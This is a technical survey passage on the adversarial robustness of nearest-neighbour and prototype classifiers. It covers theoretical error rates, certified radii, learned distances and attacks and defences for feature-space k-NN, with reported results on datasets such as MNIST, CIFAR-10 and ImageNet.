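The lower bound comes from a choice every classifier has to make. Suppose label 1 is more likely almost everywhere, but label 0 is more likely in an interval of width h. Because η is smooth, it can fall below 1/2 by at most about h^β inside the interval.

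A classifier can output 1 throughout the interval. It then predicts the less likely label on a stretch of width h, which adds about h^β to the error at each point there, so its ordinary excess error rises by about h^(β+1). Alternatively, it can output 0 inside the interval, but this creates a boundary, and the attacker can cause errors on inputs within r of it, which adds about r to the robust error. The better option raises the error by about the smaller of h^(β+1) and r.

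Erasing an interval and keeping it add the same error when its width is h = r^(1/(β+1)), so a classifier should erase narrower intervals and keep wider ones. The worst distribution has as many intervals of this width as the margin condition allows. Inputs in these intervals have η within about h^β of 1/2, so their total probability is at most about h^(αβ), which allows about h^(αβ−1) intervals. Each adds r to the error, for a total of r·h^(αβ−1) = r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

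With β = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the break-even width is 0.1, ten times the attack radius. The margin condition allows about three such intervals, each contributing 0.01, which gives the total of 0.03.

If αβ is above 1, the margin condition rules out many small intervals. A single boundary in the data is then enough to add about r to the robust error. At αβ = 1 with β above 1, a distribution can have one interval at each of many scales, which produces the logarithm.

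Smoothness can also differ between features. The attack term then depends only on the least smooth feature, while the sample-size term depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness of all the features. For example, if η has β = 0.5 in its least smooth feature, with α = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the attack term is 0.1 however smooth the other features are.

### Why the best method smooths more

A local polynomial classifier achieves these rates. It cuts the input space into cells of width h, fits a polynomial to the 0/1 labels in each cell by least squares, and outputs 1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. When every feature is equally smooth, the best h is of order n^(−1/(2β+d)) or r^(1/(β+1)), whichever is larger.

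Narrow cells follow η more closely, but they also let the classifier keep small regions whose boundaries add more robust error than removing the regions would. When αβ is below 1, the approximation error is about h^(β(1+α)) and the boundary error is about r·h^(αβ−1), which rises as h shrinks. The two errors are equal at about h = r^(1/(β+1)).

The best width depends on β, which is unknown in practice, so Zhang and colleagues hold out part of the data, measure the robust error at radius r for each candidate width, and keep the one with the lowest error. They proved that this achieves the minimax rate without knowing β or α, provided that αβ is below d when all features are equally smooth. In a simulation with 400 points and one feature, choosing the width by ordinary error led to much higher boundary susceptibility at larger radii, while choosing it by robust error raised the ordinary error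 only modestly.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose a user will accept an ordinary excess error of at most ε. Zhang and colleagues found the lowest worst-case robust error under this limit when β is at most 1 and αβ is below 1. It has three ranges, apart from the sample-size term:

- If ε is at most r^(β(1+α)), the attack term is r^(αβ).
- If ε lies between r^(β(1+α)) and r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), the attack term is r·ε^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))), which falls as ε grows.
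- If ε is larger still, the attack term is the unrestricted r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

For β = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 0.01, with plenty of data and ignoring constants, the curve looks like this:

| Ordinary excess error allowed | Cell width | Attack term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.100 |
| 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.058 |
| 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.046 |
| 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.032 |

Allowing less than 0.001 does not raise the attack term, because the attacker already succeeds on nearly all inputs where η is within r^β of 1/2. Allowing more than 0.032 does not help, because wider cells would erase regions worth keeping.

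So a method with the best rate for ordinary error cannot always have the best rate for robust error. The gap can be small. In the paper's example, with one feature, β = 1, α = 0.5 and r = n^(−1/2), the robust error is larger by a factor of n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million points. Like the rates, the curve describes the worst distribution in the class of distributions. When the labelled classes are separated, one classifier can have zero ordinary error and zero robust error.

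### Does k-NN achieve the worst-case rate?

The 2026 paper proves its upper bound only for the local polynomial classifier, and it neither proves nor cites a rate for k-NN under worst-case attacks. Xing and colleagues proved a rate for k-NN, but only under the weaker perturbations. The 2018 large-k theorem covers worst-case attacks, but only for inputs well away from the Bayes boundary, and most of the excess error arises closer to the boundary.

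The local polynomial proof does not extend directly to k-NN. A polynomial of fixed degree can cross 1/2 only a limited number of times along a line through a cell, and the proof uses this to limit how much boundary the classifier has. A k-NN vote can cross 1/2 many times over the same distance.

The result still suggests a heuristic value for k, namely the number of training points in a ball as wide as the best cell. This is about n·r^(d/(β+1)), or about 100 for 10,000 points, two features, β = 1 and r = 0.01. For a fixed r, this k grows in proportion to n, whereas the convergence theorems for k-NN require k/n to tend to 0.

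Zhang and colleagues compared their classifier with two nearest-neighbour defences and two forms of adversarial training for neural networks. They used data on 569 breast tumours described by three features, each rescaled to the range 0 to 1. They trained every method for r = 0.08 and averaged the test error over 17 radii from 0 to 0.08 and 100 random splits.

| Method | Mean test error |
|---|---|
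| Local polynomial classifier | 6.4% |
| Adversarial training (standard) | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 7.0% |
| k-NN after adversarial pruning | 8.9% |
| 1-NN with the 2018 method | 9.6% |

The nearest-neighbour methods were worse at every radius. The comparison favours the local polynomial classifier, because with only three features each cell contains enough data. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so the same data would be spread more thinly with more features.

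### Regression and the cost of fitting every point

In regression the target is a number, so there is no decision boundary. Peng and Yang studied this problem first, beginning with the largest error over all inputs in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024). Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, extended the analysis to average errors. For squared error, the attacker moves an input by up to r to make the prediction as far as possible from the true function's value at the original input. The minimax rate is

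r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The first term is the square of how much the true function can change over a distance r. With β = 1, two features and r = 0.1, this term is 0.01, and the second term falls to that level at 10,000 points. A cell width of order r is enough here, compared with r^(1/(β+1)) in classification. At r = 0.01 and β = 1, these widths are 0.01 and 0.1. The 2025 estimator also fits local polynomials, and a version that does not require knowing β comes within a logarithmic factor of the best rate.

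Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied methods that interpolate, or fit every training point exactly. Without an attacker, interpolation need not make error fall more slowly with more data. A method can fit a noisy training value with a spike so narrow that a random test input almost never lands on it, but an attacker can move the input onto the spike.

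Peng and Yang's lower bound for every interpolating method adds a third term to the rate. It is the average, over inputs x, of the largest squared noise among the training points within r of x. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², this maximum grows as more training points fall within r. In the unit square with r = 0.1, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of training points within r of an input from about 31 to about 3,100, and the expected largest squared noise from roughly 6σ² to 14σ². They call this effect, in which more data makes an interpolating method less robust, the curse of sample size.

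Methods can avoid the penalty by fitting the training data loosely. If a method may miss each training value by up to δ, the extra term includes only noise larger than δ, so it disappears when δ exceeds nearly all the noise.

A 1-NN classifier also fits every training label exactly, so more data makes it fragile when labels are noisy. Peng and Yang suggest that interpolation may be a key cause of fragility in neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly. But their extra term comes entirely from noise in the training outputs, so it explains less about image datasets with few wrong labels.

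## Learning the prototypes or the distance for robustness

Adversarial pruning deletes some training points and leaves the rest unchanged. Another defence replaces the training data with a small set of labelled prototypes and moves them during training until the margins are large. A third keeps the stored points and learns the distance used to compare inputs with them.

### A certificate from the two closest prototypes

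Moving an input by δ changes its distances to the prototypes in the same way as moving every prototype by −δ. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) uses this to analyse attacks in terms of how far the prototypes can move.

Let d⁺ be the distance from an input to the closest prototype with the right label, and d⁻ the distance to the closest prototype with a wrong one. If every prototype moves by at most r, d⁺ grows by at most r and d⁻ shrinks by at most r, so, as for 1-NN, the certified radius is

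(d⁻ − d⁺)/2.

Saralajew and colleagues call this quantity the hypothesis margin. The classifier already computes both distances, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. It holds for any distance based on a seminorm, which is like a norm except that some non-zero changes can have length zero (for example, changes to a feature it ignores).

The hypothesis margin lets each prototype move in its own worst direction, whereas an attack shifts them all together relative to the input, so the margin can certify a much smaller radius than the true one. On an MNIST classifier that Voráček and Hein trained, it certified a mean ℓ2 radius of 0.39. The bisector bound certified 1.86, or 1.96 after restricting the attacker to valid pixel values, and the exact mean was 1.99. As with 1-NN, the ratio of the bisector bound to the hypothesis margin is (d⁺ + d⁻) divided by the distance between the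 two prototypes. A ratio of almost five therefore suggests that images typically lie much farther from their two closest prototypes than those prototypes lie from each other.

### Training for a large margin

Learning vector quantization is an older family of methods that move prototypes towards inputs of their own class and away from others. The version that Saralajew and colleagues used most, generalised learning vector quantization (GLVQ), minimises the average of

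(d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻)

over the training inputs. This ratio lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the prediction is right. Making it more negative widens the gap between the two distances, and dividing by their sum keeps training stable. They also tried max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε), which reaches zero as soon as an input's certified radius reaches ε. Although the GLVQ ratio does not target a particular ε, it often gave the better guarantee at almost every ε.

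Using prototypes does not make a classifier robust without such an objective. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a probabilistic version that weights all the prototypes and minimises the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train neural networks. On MNIST, its error was 1.70% on unaltered images, compared with 3.66% for GLVQ. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, its error rose to 100%, while GLVQ's was provably at most 20.58%.

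Voráček and Hein trained on the tighter bisector bound. Their classifier, which they call PNPC, maximises the average over training inputs of

min(certified radius, R),

where R is a cap. Without a cap, training could give a few inputs enormous radii at the expense of many others. For a misclassified input they use minus the distance back to the right side of the boundary, so that it still influences the prototypes. Apart from these errors, the objective has a direct meaning, because the average capped radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, from 0 to R.

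### How the cost depends on the number of prototypes

PNPC has 400 prototypes per class on MNIST, 4,000 in all, compared with 60,000 stored points for 1-NN. The cost of a certificate depends on how many pairs of right and wrong prototypes it uses:

- The hypothesis margin needs only the two closest prototypes, so it adds nothing that grows with their number.
- A bisector bound that uses only the closest right prototype needs one bisector for each of the 3,600 wrong prototypes, which is cheap enough for training.
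- The full bisector bound uses up to 400 × 3,600 = 1.44 million pairs per image, compared with about 324 million for 1-NN on all of MNIST.
- The exact radius could need 3,600 quadratic programs, each with 400 constraints.

In practice the bounds eliminate nearly all the programs. For ℓ2 changes, Voráček and Hein's bound was exact on 32.6% of the correctly classified MNIST images, and the exact method took an average of 1.77 programs and 0.49 seconds per image. Computing the lower bounds for the whole test set took 33 seconds, while the exact radii took well over an hour. A faster certificate took less than two seconds and proved 67% robust accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.58, where the exact value is 73%.

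Certifying neural networks takes much more computation. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and the version that Saralajew and colleagues compared needed about 100,000 network evaluations per image. They report that it takes 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, about as long as GLVQ takes to certify the whole test set.

### Certified accuracy compared with neural networks

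The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST for ℓ2 changes, as Voráček and Hein reported it in 2022. The first three rows are exact robust accuracies. The rest are lower bounds, and those for smoothing hold only with high probability.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.58 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
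| 1-NN | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Network, GloRob | 97.0% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Network, orthogonal convolutions | 98.1% | – | 61.0% | – |
| Network, CAP | 88.1% | – | 44.5% | – |
| Smoothed network, noise 0.5 | 98.7% | 81.8% | – | 0% |
| Smoothed network, noise 1 | 93.7% | 62.7% | – | 44.9% |

Better certification accounts for part of GLVQ's result. With the hypothesis margin, Saralajew and colleagues could prove only 34.4% robust accuracy at radius 1.58 for a GLVQ model, but the exact method gives the true figure, 67.1%.

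PNPC leads the networks in provable robust accuracy but may not lead in true robust accuracy. At radius 1.58, GloRob kept 81.9% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is between 62.8% and 81.9%, a range that includes PNPC's 73.0%.

Prototype classifiers did well on MNIST under ℓ2 but did worse than networks under ℓ∞ and on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the highest certified accuracy that the two papers report for a prototype classifier and for a network without smoothing, for each of five combinations of dataset and attack.

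| Dataset | Allowed change | Prototypes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2 up to 1.58 | 73.0% | 62.8% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 80.8% | 93.1% |
| MNIST | ℓ1 up to 1, ℓ2 up to 0.3 or ℓ∞ up to 0.1 | 85.8% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 up to 36/255 | 44.0% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 20.4% | 32.0% |

In the third row, the attacker can choose any of the three kinds of change for each image. An ℓ2 prototype classifier suits this test because its boundaries are flat and its exact radius can be computed for all three norms. The fourth row's prototype classifier is a variant of GLVQ that stores one 100-dimensional flat surface per class instead of separate points. The 44.0% is computed from the hypothesis margin, so the true robust accuracy may be higher.

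Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low because pixel distances match the content of photographs poorly. PNPC classifies 49.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 35.7% for 1-NN. Replacing the pixel distance with one computed by a neural network raises accuracy to 80.3%, but the guarantee then covers only changes measured by that distance.

These prototype classifiers led certified networks on MNIST in 2022, but the lead may not have lasted. The certified accuracy of networks at radius 1.58 was rising quickly, from 44.5% for CAP (2018) to 62.8% for GloRob (2021). On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifiers' certified accuracy under ℓ2 is at least 16 points below that of the best certified network, which can only have improved since 2022.

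### Learning the distance

Metric learning keeps the stored points and changes how the classifier measures distance. The usual choice is a Mahalanobis distance, which weights features and combinations of features through a matrix M:

d_M(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′).

If M = GᵀG, this is the squared ℓ2 distance between the points after multiplying both by G. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, worked out what such a distance does to the radius in the original space. For an own-label point x_i and an opposing point x_j, the shortest ℓ2 change that makes an input z equally far from both has length

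(d_M(z, x_j) − d_M(z, x_i)) / (2‖M(x_j − x_i)‖).

With M equal to the identity, this is the bisector distance for ordinary 1-NN. Scaling M by a constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so a larger scale does not improve robustness. Bisectors are still flat under any Mahalanobis distance, so the quadratic-program method gives exact radii for 1-NN.

A learned distance can correct errors but reduce robustness. Suppose the classifier stores one label-0 point at (0, 0) and one label-1 point at (2, 0.2). The first feature differs a lot between the classes but is noisy, and the second differs by only 0.2 but is reliable. A label-1 input at (0.8, 0.2) is closer to (0, 0) under ℓ2, so 1-NN misclassifies it. Multiplying the second feature by 10 before the search fixes the error, because the input is then closer to the label-1 point.

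For an input at (0, 0), the distance to the label-1 point has risen from 2.01 to 2.83, so the margin looks about 40% larger. But the attacker's changes are still measured in the original features, and a change to the second feature now counts ten times as much in the classifier's distance. By the formula, the ordinary ℓ2 radius has fallen from 1.005 to 0.199. Saralajew and colleagues also warn that a learned distance can be robust to changes measured by that distance but fragile under ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

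### What metric learning does to robustness in practice

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary ℓ2 distance with several established methods for learning M. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) maximises a smooth estimate of 1-NN accuracy on the training set, and large-margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) pushes differently labelled points apart by a margin in the learned distance. Their own method, ARML, maximises the certified radius in the original space. For each training input, it samples a nearby point with the same label and one with a different label, evaluates the formula above, and updates G by gradient steps to increase the result. The input does not count as its own neighbour, since otherwise every training input would have a neighbour with its own label at distance 0.

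The table gives 1-NN's error without an attack, followed by its exact error under ℓ2 changes of the size shown.

| Dataset (ℓ2 radius) | ℓ2 distance | NCA | LMNN | ARML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1.0) | 3.3% → 27.4% | 2.5% → 45.2% | 3.2% → 99.9% | 2.4% → 22.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (1.0) | 14.5% → 60.6% | 11.6% → 83.4% | 14.2% → 99.1% | 12.7% → 56.8% |
| USPS digits (1.0) | 4.5% → 58.5% | 5.6% → 88.8% | 4.6% → 100% | 4.3% → 56.5% |
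| Pendigits (0.2) | 3.2% → 34.7% | 3.4% → 58.6% | 2.9% → 57.0% | 2.8% → 34.4% |
| Satimage (0.15) | 10.8% → 64.2% | 10.3% → 71.0% | 9.2% → 66.5% | 9.5% → 60.5% |
| Splice (0.2) | 32.0% → 67.7% | 13.0% → 40.4% | 19.0% → 53.3% | 13.0% → 37.0% |

On MNIST, NCA removes about a quarter of the ordinary errors but raises the robust error by 18 points. LMNN hardly changes the ordinary error but makes nearly every image vulnerable, although it is designed to create large margins. Splice is the exception because ℓ2 distance is so inaccurate on it that the gain in accuracy outweighs the smaller margins.

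ARML had the lowest robust error on all six datasets at every radius tested, and its ordinary error was always lower than ℓ2's. Its advantage over plain ℓ2 distance was modest, at 0.3 to 5.2 points except on Splice. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the loss of robustness that NCA and LMNN cause. Learning prototypes helped far more on MNIST, where PNPC's robust accuracy at radius 1.5 was 23 points above 1-NN's, while ARML's was less than 7 points above. One likely reason is that PNPC can place each prototype separately, whereas ARML applies a single linear map to all the data.

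For 11-NN, Wang and colleagues could only bound the robust error. On MNIST at radius 1.0, the bounds are 10.4% and 36.0% with ℓ2 distance, and 7.7% and 27.6% with ARML. ARML lowers both bounds, but the ranges overlap, and the lower bounds come from a black-box attack, a type that does poorly against nearest neighbours. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) also enlarges the margin against attacks in the original space, and reports certified robustness without losing classification performance.

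### Distances that vary from place to place

A single matrix M applies the same weights everywhere, but a feature may matter in one region and be noise in another. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) gives each input x its own matrix M(x), which blends the weights attached to a few anchor points according to how close x is to each. A genetic algorithm searches for the weights. One term in its objective rewards a large value of (d⁻ − d⁺)/(d⁻ + d⁺), which is the GLVQ ratio with its sign reversed and with distances measured to the nearest training points rather than to prototypes.

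The local weights help when the relevant feature differs between regions of the input. In a synthetic problem where one feature determines the label on the left and another on the right, the method's accuracy was 93.2%, against 91.4% for a single set of weights found by the same search. With eight irrelevant features added, the method's accuracy fell to 83.1% and the single set's to 90.4%.

Moving an input now has two effects, since it changes the input's position and also the matrix that measures its distances. Touza bounds them together with a constant κ: a change δ alters the distance to any training point by at most κ‖δ‖. As in the triangle-inequality certificate, 1-NN keeps its label as long as

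2κ‖δ‖ < d⁻ − d⁺,

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest training point with the predicted label and d⁻ the distance to the nearest with another label.

For a fixed matrix, κ is the largest factor by which G can stretch a change. In the two-point example κ is 10, and the bound certifies a radius of 2.83/20 = 0.14, while the true radius is 0.199. A varying matrix adds a second term, which grows with how quickly the weights can change between anchors and with the size of the region containing the data.

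That second term makes the bound very weak at the settings in Touza's experiments. Log-weights may range from −3 to 3, and the smallest permitted stretch is 0.1. With these values, κ is at least 1,200 on any dataset, so a gap of 5 between the two distances certifies an ℓ2 change of only about 0.002. κ is this large partly because it covers every set of weights the search could have chosen. A constant computed only for the chosen weights would be smaller.

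Touza tests robustness with Gaussian noise on standardised features and reports no certified radii. Across 13 datasets, noise with standard deviation 0.5 lowered the method's accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 3.8 for ℓ2 distance, 4.1 for LMNN and 6.5 for NCA. Touza attributes much of the loss to the choice of k. Cross-validation on the training data usually selected k = 1 for the evolved distances and NCA, compared with a median of 6 for ℓ2 distance, and a single neighbour is the easiest to displace.

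A classifier can do well in these noise tests and still be fragile under exact attacks. Under random noise, LMNN loses only slightly more accuracy than ℓ2 distance, but on MNIST the smallest adversarial changes that fool it are far smaller than those for ℓ2. A random change spreads over all the features, and only a small part of it falls in the few directions that a learned distance stretches most.

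## Classifying by neighbours in a neural network's feature space

A learned Mahalanobis distance applies one linear map to every input before the search. Replacing that map with a neural network, which is nonlinear, can make nearest-neighbour classification accurate even on photographs, where pixel distance is a poor guide to content.

By pixel distance, an image can be closer to a blank one than to a slightly shifted copy of itself. For example, an image might show a vertical white stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Shifting the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, an ℓ2 distance of √40, or about 6.3. Erasing it changes only 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5. Changes in position, lighting and background have similar effects in photographs, which helps explain why 1-NN on raw pixels does poorly on CIFAR-10.

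Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a vector of numbers, called its features. Training tends to bring the features of same-class images together in the later layers. A feature-space k-NN stores the features of every training image, computes those of a new image and takes a vote among the training images with the closest features. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner found that k-NN with k = 75 on the features of a 20-layer network was 93.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, the same as the network itself.

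An attacker can still move the features a long way with a small change to the pixels. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed several defences that use neighbours in feature space. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because stronger attacks removed much of the apparent robustness.

### Deep k-NN

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, searched for neighbours at every layer of a network, not only the last. Their classifier, Deep k-NN, works as follows:

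1. Train a network as usual, pass every training image through it and store the output of each layer.
2. For a test input z, find the k training images at each layer whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to z's. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.)
3. For each label j, count the neighbours across all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(z, j).
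4. Compute the same count for each image in a calibration set, which is a set of labelled images held out from training, using the image's true label.
5. Give each label j a p-value, the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(z, j). Output the label with the largest p-value.

The last two steps come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new example with held-out ones to judge how unusual it is. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75 and, for MNIST, 750 calibration images.

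With four layers, an input has 300 neighbours. Suppose 290 of them have the label 4 and ten have the label 9. The nonconformity is 10 for label 4 and 290 for label 9. If 300 of the 750 calibration images have at least ten neighbours with the wrong label, and none has 290 or more, the p-values are 0.4 for label 4 and 0 for label 9, so the classifier outputs 4.

In Deep k-NN, a label with more votes never has a smaller p-value than a label with fewer. Apart from ties, the classifier therefore outputs the most common label among all 300 neighbours, and calibration does not affect the prediction. Calibration does determine the credibility score, which is the largest p-value. Papernot and McDaniel proposed using this score to spot suspicious inputs.

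Deep k-NN was about as accurate as the underlying network on unaltered images (99.1% compared with 99.2% on MNIST). Papernot and McDaniel argued that it would be more robust because an adversarial image still resembles its true class in the early layers, and neighbours from those layers can outvote neighbours from the later ones. They tested this with three standard attacks on the network: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network. The table gives accuracy under attack.

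| Dataset | Attack | Network | Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single step | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Single step | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Single step | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Traffic signs | Iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

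These attacks target the network and ignore the neighbours, so they test whether adversarial examples made for the network also fool the neighbour-based classifier. The high figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack are the least informative, because the attack stops just past the network's decision boundary and any classifier with a slightly different boundary is likely to recover the true label.

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack. It finds the image from another class with the first-layer representation closest to the input's, then changes the input to match that representation. The attack fooled Deep k-NN on 19.6% of MNIST images with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with changes of up to 0.1. They noted that many of the images that fooled the classifier had become ambiguous to a human or showed the wrong digit.

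### Attacking all the layers at once

An attacker doesn't need to match any particular image, or to win the vote at the first layer, which supplies only 75 of the 300 neighbours. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner adapted their smooth-vote attack on plain k-NN to all the layers together. It minimises

Σ over layers λ and guide images xᵢ of σ(‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(z + δ)‖ − η_λ).

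Here f_λ is the output of layer λ, and η_λ is a fixed threshold, the average distance at that layer from a training image to its 75th neighbour. The guide images are the 75 images of one other class closest to z at the first layer. The sigmoid σ is near 0 when a guide image is close enough to get a vote and near 1 when too far away. The sum therefore approximates the number of votes the attacker has yet to win, and it has a usable gradient.

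Sitawarin and Wagner compared this attack with the first-layer attack on their own copy of Deep k-NN for MNIST, which was 98.83% accurate on unaltered images.

| Constraint | Accuracy, first-layer attack | Accuracy, all-layer attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ change of at most 0.2 | 88.91% | 17.44% |
| ℓ2 change of about 3.4 on average | 50.04% | 0.59% |
| ℓ2 change kept small by a penalty | 16.02% (mean size 3.459) | 0% (mean size 2.164) |

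The all-layer attack reduced accuracy to zero with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When the attack succeeded, neighbours in the first layer generally still had the true label, while nearly all of those in the last layer had the wrong one. The ℓ∞ changes usually left the digit recognisable, but some ℓ2 changes altered it, for instance by closing the top of a 4 so that it looked like a 9.

### Neighbours in adversarially trained features

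In their follow-up, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the network's final layer with a 75-NN vote and trained some of the networks on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the mean ℓ2 size of the changes that fooled the classifier.

| Features | Network alone | k-NN on its features |
|---|---|---|
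| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.8%, 1.468 | 98.7%, 2.105 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 94.7%, 2.906 | 97.3%, 3.038 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.0%, 0.212 | 93.0%, 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.5%, 1.240 | 79.5%, 2.297 |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. On CIFAR-10, k-NN on ordinary features was even more fragile than the network. On MNIST, searching the raw pixels gave a mean of 3.139, higher than with any feature extractor tested, but accuracy was only 94.6%.

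The last column may overstate the benefit of k-NN because the two columns come from different attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack on a network follows the gradient of the actual decision rule, but the attack on k-NN uses a heuristic that pulls the input's features towards those of a nearby group from another class. Sitawarin and Wagner saw this problem with one of their MNIST models trained against ℓ∞ changes. It seemed very robust to the gradient attack, but an attack that uses only the classifier's output labels fooled it with changes averaging about 2.0.

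### Searching billions of web images

*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest defence of this kind. The defence is based on the idea that an adversarial change moves an image away from the set of natural images, so replacing the image with its nearest natural neighbours should undo the change. The system finds an image's 50 nearest neighbours in the features of a 50-layer network and averages the network's predicted class probabilities for them, so the neighbours need no human labels. It gives more weight to neighbours with one clearly most likely class.

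Dubey and colleagues tested classification by neighbours in feature space on ImageNet, using changes with an ℓ2 norm equal to 6% of the image's own. The attacker used either the same network or a smaller one, and did not know about the neighbour search.

| Database | Unaltered images | Attack made on the same network | Attack made on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
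| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion images chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

For a given type of database, accuracy rose by a fixed number of points each time the database doubled in size. Choosing images by hashtag raised accuracy by one to four points at the same database size. The 50-billion-image database also uses more heavily compressed features, so its lower accuracy may not be due only to choosing images at random. Features from earlier layers lost less accuracy under attack but were less accurate to begin with.

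These figures are for an attacker who does not know about the defence. Dubey and colleagues also designed two attacks that use the neighbours. One includes the network's loss on an image's neighbours, and the other moves the image's features away from those of its neighbours. The defence provided only limited robustness when the attacker had the same database as the defender. It was more robust when the two databases had few images in common, but its accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap increased. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a secret database is insecure against a true white-box attacker, but argue that it may be practical because hundreds of millions of images are hard to copy.

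### Stronger attacks in 2020 and 2022

In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner tested their improved gradient attack on all three designs, using the first 100 MNIST test images that each classifier got right. The next table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the changes found by the 2019 attack and by the 2020 attack.

| Classifier | Ordinary features | Adversarially trained features |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, all layers | 1.993 → 1.754 | 2.679 → 2.463 |
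| 5-NN on the last convolutional layer | 2.096 → 1.518 | 2.935 → 2.299 |
| Small version of the web-search design | 2.006 → 1.261 | 2.699 → 2.398 |

For comparison, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a mean change of 1.397 for the ordinary network and 2.826 for the adversarially trained one. 5-NN on adversarially trained features looked slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network under the 2019 attack (2.935 against 2.826), but was clearly less robust under the 2020 attack. However, the k-NN versions were more accurate on unaltered images (96.8% to 98.7%) than the adversarially trained network (96.5%).

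This evidence is limited to small networks and one easy dataset. Sitawarin and Wagner did not test the web-search design on ImageNet and said they could not conclude it would fail there. They also did not repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment from their follow-up.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, developed a stronger attack for CIFAR-10 and for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. At a chosen layer, they take the K training images of each class that are closest to the input and average their similarities to it. With s_c as the average for class c and y as the true class, their loss is

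−log( exp(s_y/τ) / Σ_c exp(s_c/τ) ).

The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss changes with small differences in similarity. Suppose there are two classes and τ is 0.03. If the averages are 0.90 for the true class and 0.87 for the other, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the attacker reverses the averages, the fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The attack raises this loss by taking gradient steps on the pixels.

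The first table below gives the accuracy of 5-NN on the features of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The imitation attack, by Li and colleagues, trains a small network to reproduce the vote.

| Layers searched | Imitation attack | 2019 attack | ASK attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 58.9% | 60.7% | 35.1% |
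| Fourth block | 50.5% | 50.8% | 36.7% |
| Both | 54.1% | 54.9% | 41.0% |

Evaluations with the older attacks therefore overstated robust accuracy by 13 to 26 points. Hiding which layers the classifier searches gives little protection. When the classifier searched only the fourth block, an attack on both the third and fourth blocks reduced accuracy to 37.1%, almost as low as an attack on the fourth alone. The inputs on which the attack failed were mostly deep inside their own class. All 50 nearest neighbours agreed on the label for 87% of these inputs, compared with 23% of those on which it succeeded.

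The same paper uses the neighbour loss for defence, training the network to minimise its ordinary loss on one set of adversarial examples and the neighbour loss on another.

| Layers searched | Standard adversarial training | ASK defence |
|---|---|---|
| Third block | 35.1% | 42.7% |
| Fourth block | 36.7% | 43.6% |
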